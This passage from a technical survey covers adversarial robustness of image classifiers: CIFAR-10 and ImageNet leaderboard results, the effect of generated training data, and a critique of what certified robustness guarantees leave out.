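| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

With the same WRN-70-16 architecture, the run with 50 million generated images is 13.6 points more robust than the run without them. The two runs also differ in other training details, so the images may not explain the whole difference. At 300 million images, the larger network scores 2.1 points higher than one with less than a quarter of its parameters.

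The training method matters less but is not negligible. Without extra or generated images, the best WRN-34-10 on the leaderboard reaches 58.04% robust accuracy, five points above TRADES. With 20 million generated images, a revised divergence loss improves WRN-28-10 by only 0.4 points. Without generated images, DyART's boundary weighting gained 1.5 points over adversarial training. Adding 10 million generated images raised its robust accuracy by another 9.2 points, to 63.89%.

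These gains may level off before 100%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the scaling study behind WRN-94-16 found a plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the best entry in the model list of May 2026 is a Swin-L transformer with about 197 million parameters. It has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy, which is 0.12 points above another Swin-L. That lead is far smaller than the standard error, which is 0.7 points when testing on 5,000 images, as in RobustBench's example command.

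A much larger network outside that list does better. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a gain of 11.4 points over the previous ℓ∞ record. Its vision transformer has about a billion parameters and reaches 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, according to the paper's code repository. The model trained on 5.12 billion low-resolution images from a web collection, counting repeats, and then on ImageNet at higher resolution. The leaderboard's lists include no model trained with a local Lipschitz penalty at this scale, so it is unknown whether one would help.

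*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tests a local penalty on a modern ImageNet network by penalizing the loss gradient at unaltered images. A Swin-L trained this way has 79.36% clean and 53.82% robust accuracy, compared with 78.92% and 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L. The gap in robust accuracy is under six points, much smaller than in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. Swin-L has smooth activations, which may make the gradient at an image a better guide to how the loss changes nearby.

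### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within a given radius in a given norm, and some harmless-looking changes are large in every ℓp norm. If a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels in three colour channels from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 change is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 69 times the usual certified radius of 36/255.

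Natural changes in the images also fall outside the guarantee. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog and found 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the corruptions in that collection. These networks have no certificates, but their results show that resistance to small pixel changes does not necessarily carry over to weather, so a classifier intended for use in fog has to be tested on foggy images.

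A certificate can also apply to a wrong prediction. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a randomized classifier that ignores its input and predicts one particular class with probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing with a noise level of σ = 0.5 would certify every image at a radius of about 0.34, including all the images from other classes. Certified accuracy doesn't count those misclassified images, but a deployed system can't exclude them because it has no labels.

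### Do certificates improve security?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently provide more security theatre than security. An input may already be an adversarial example when the classifier receives it, and its certificate then guarantees that the attacker's label will not change within the certified radius. Researchers often describe this radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, but that description assumes that the input is clean. They argue that an operator therefore cannot use the existence of a certificate to determine whether someone has tampered with the input, and that the smaller radii expected for adversarial examples are only a heuristic.

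That last point is too strong if the attacker has a known limit ε, because a successful adversarial example then cannot have a certified radius above ε. Zhang and colleagues use this relation in the detector described in the previous section. On an ImageNet transformer at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the detector rejected all the attacks they tried and 3.6% of unaltered images. But most of Cullen and colleagues' argument still holds, because a real attacker need not stay within ε or keep to the same norm, and 0.1 is a very small radius for a photograph.

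They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where adversarial examples cannot be, and recommend showing the certificates only to trusted users. This matters most when the attacker can only query the system, because someone who has the network's weights can compute the certificates anyway.

Their paper considers two objections. The first is that a partial guarantee is better than none. They agree, but say the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other protections. The second is that certification is still basic research for specialists, who understand its limits. They reply that the results will reach people who do not understand these limits, so researchers should explain them now. The worry about complacency is plausible, but the paper supports it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees and gives no evidence that operators of certified classifiers have dropped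 other defences.

Its practical proposals do not depend on that worry. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to report memory use, running time and how well the computation can be split across processors, because smoothing needs many independent network evaluations while interval methods need more memory at once. They also want tests on data closer to the intended use, and shared, audited code. They point out that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret unless the user knows whether other real images lie within that distance.
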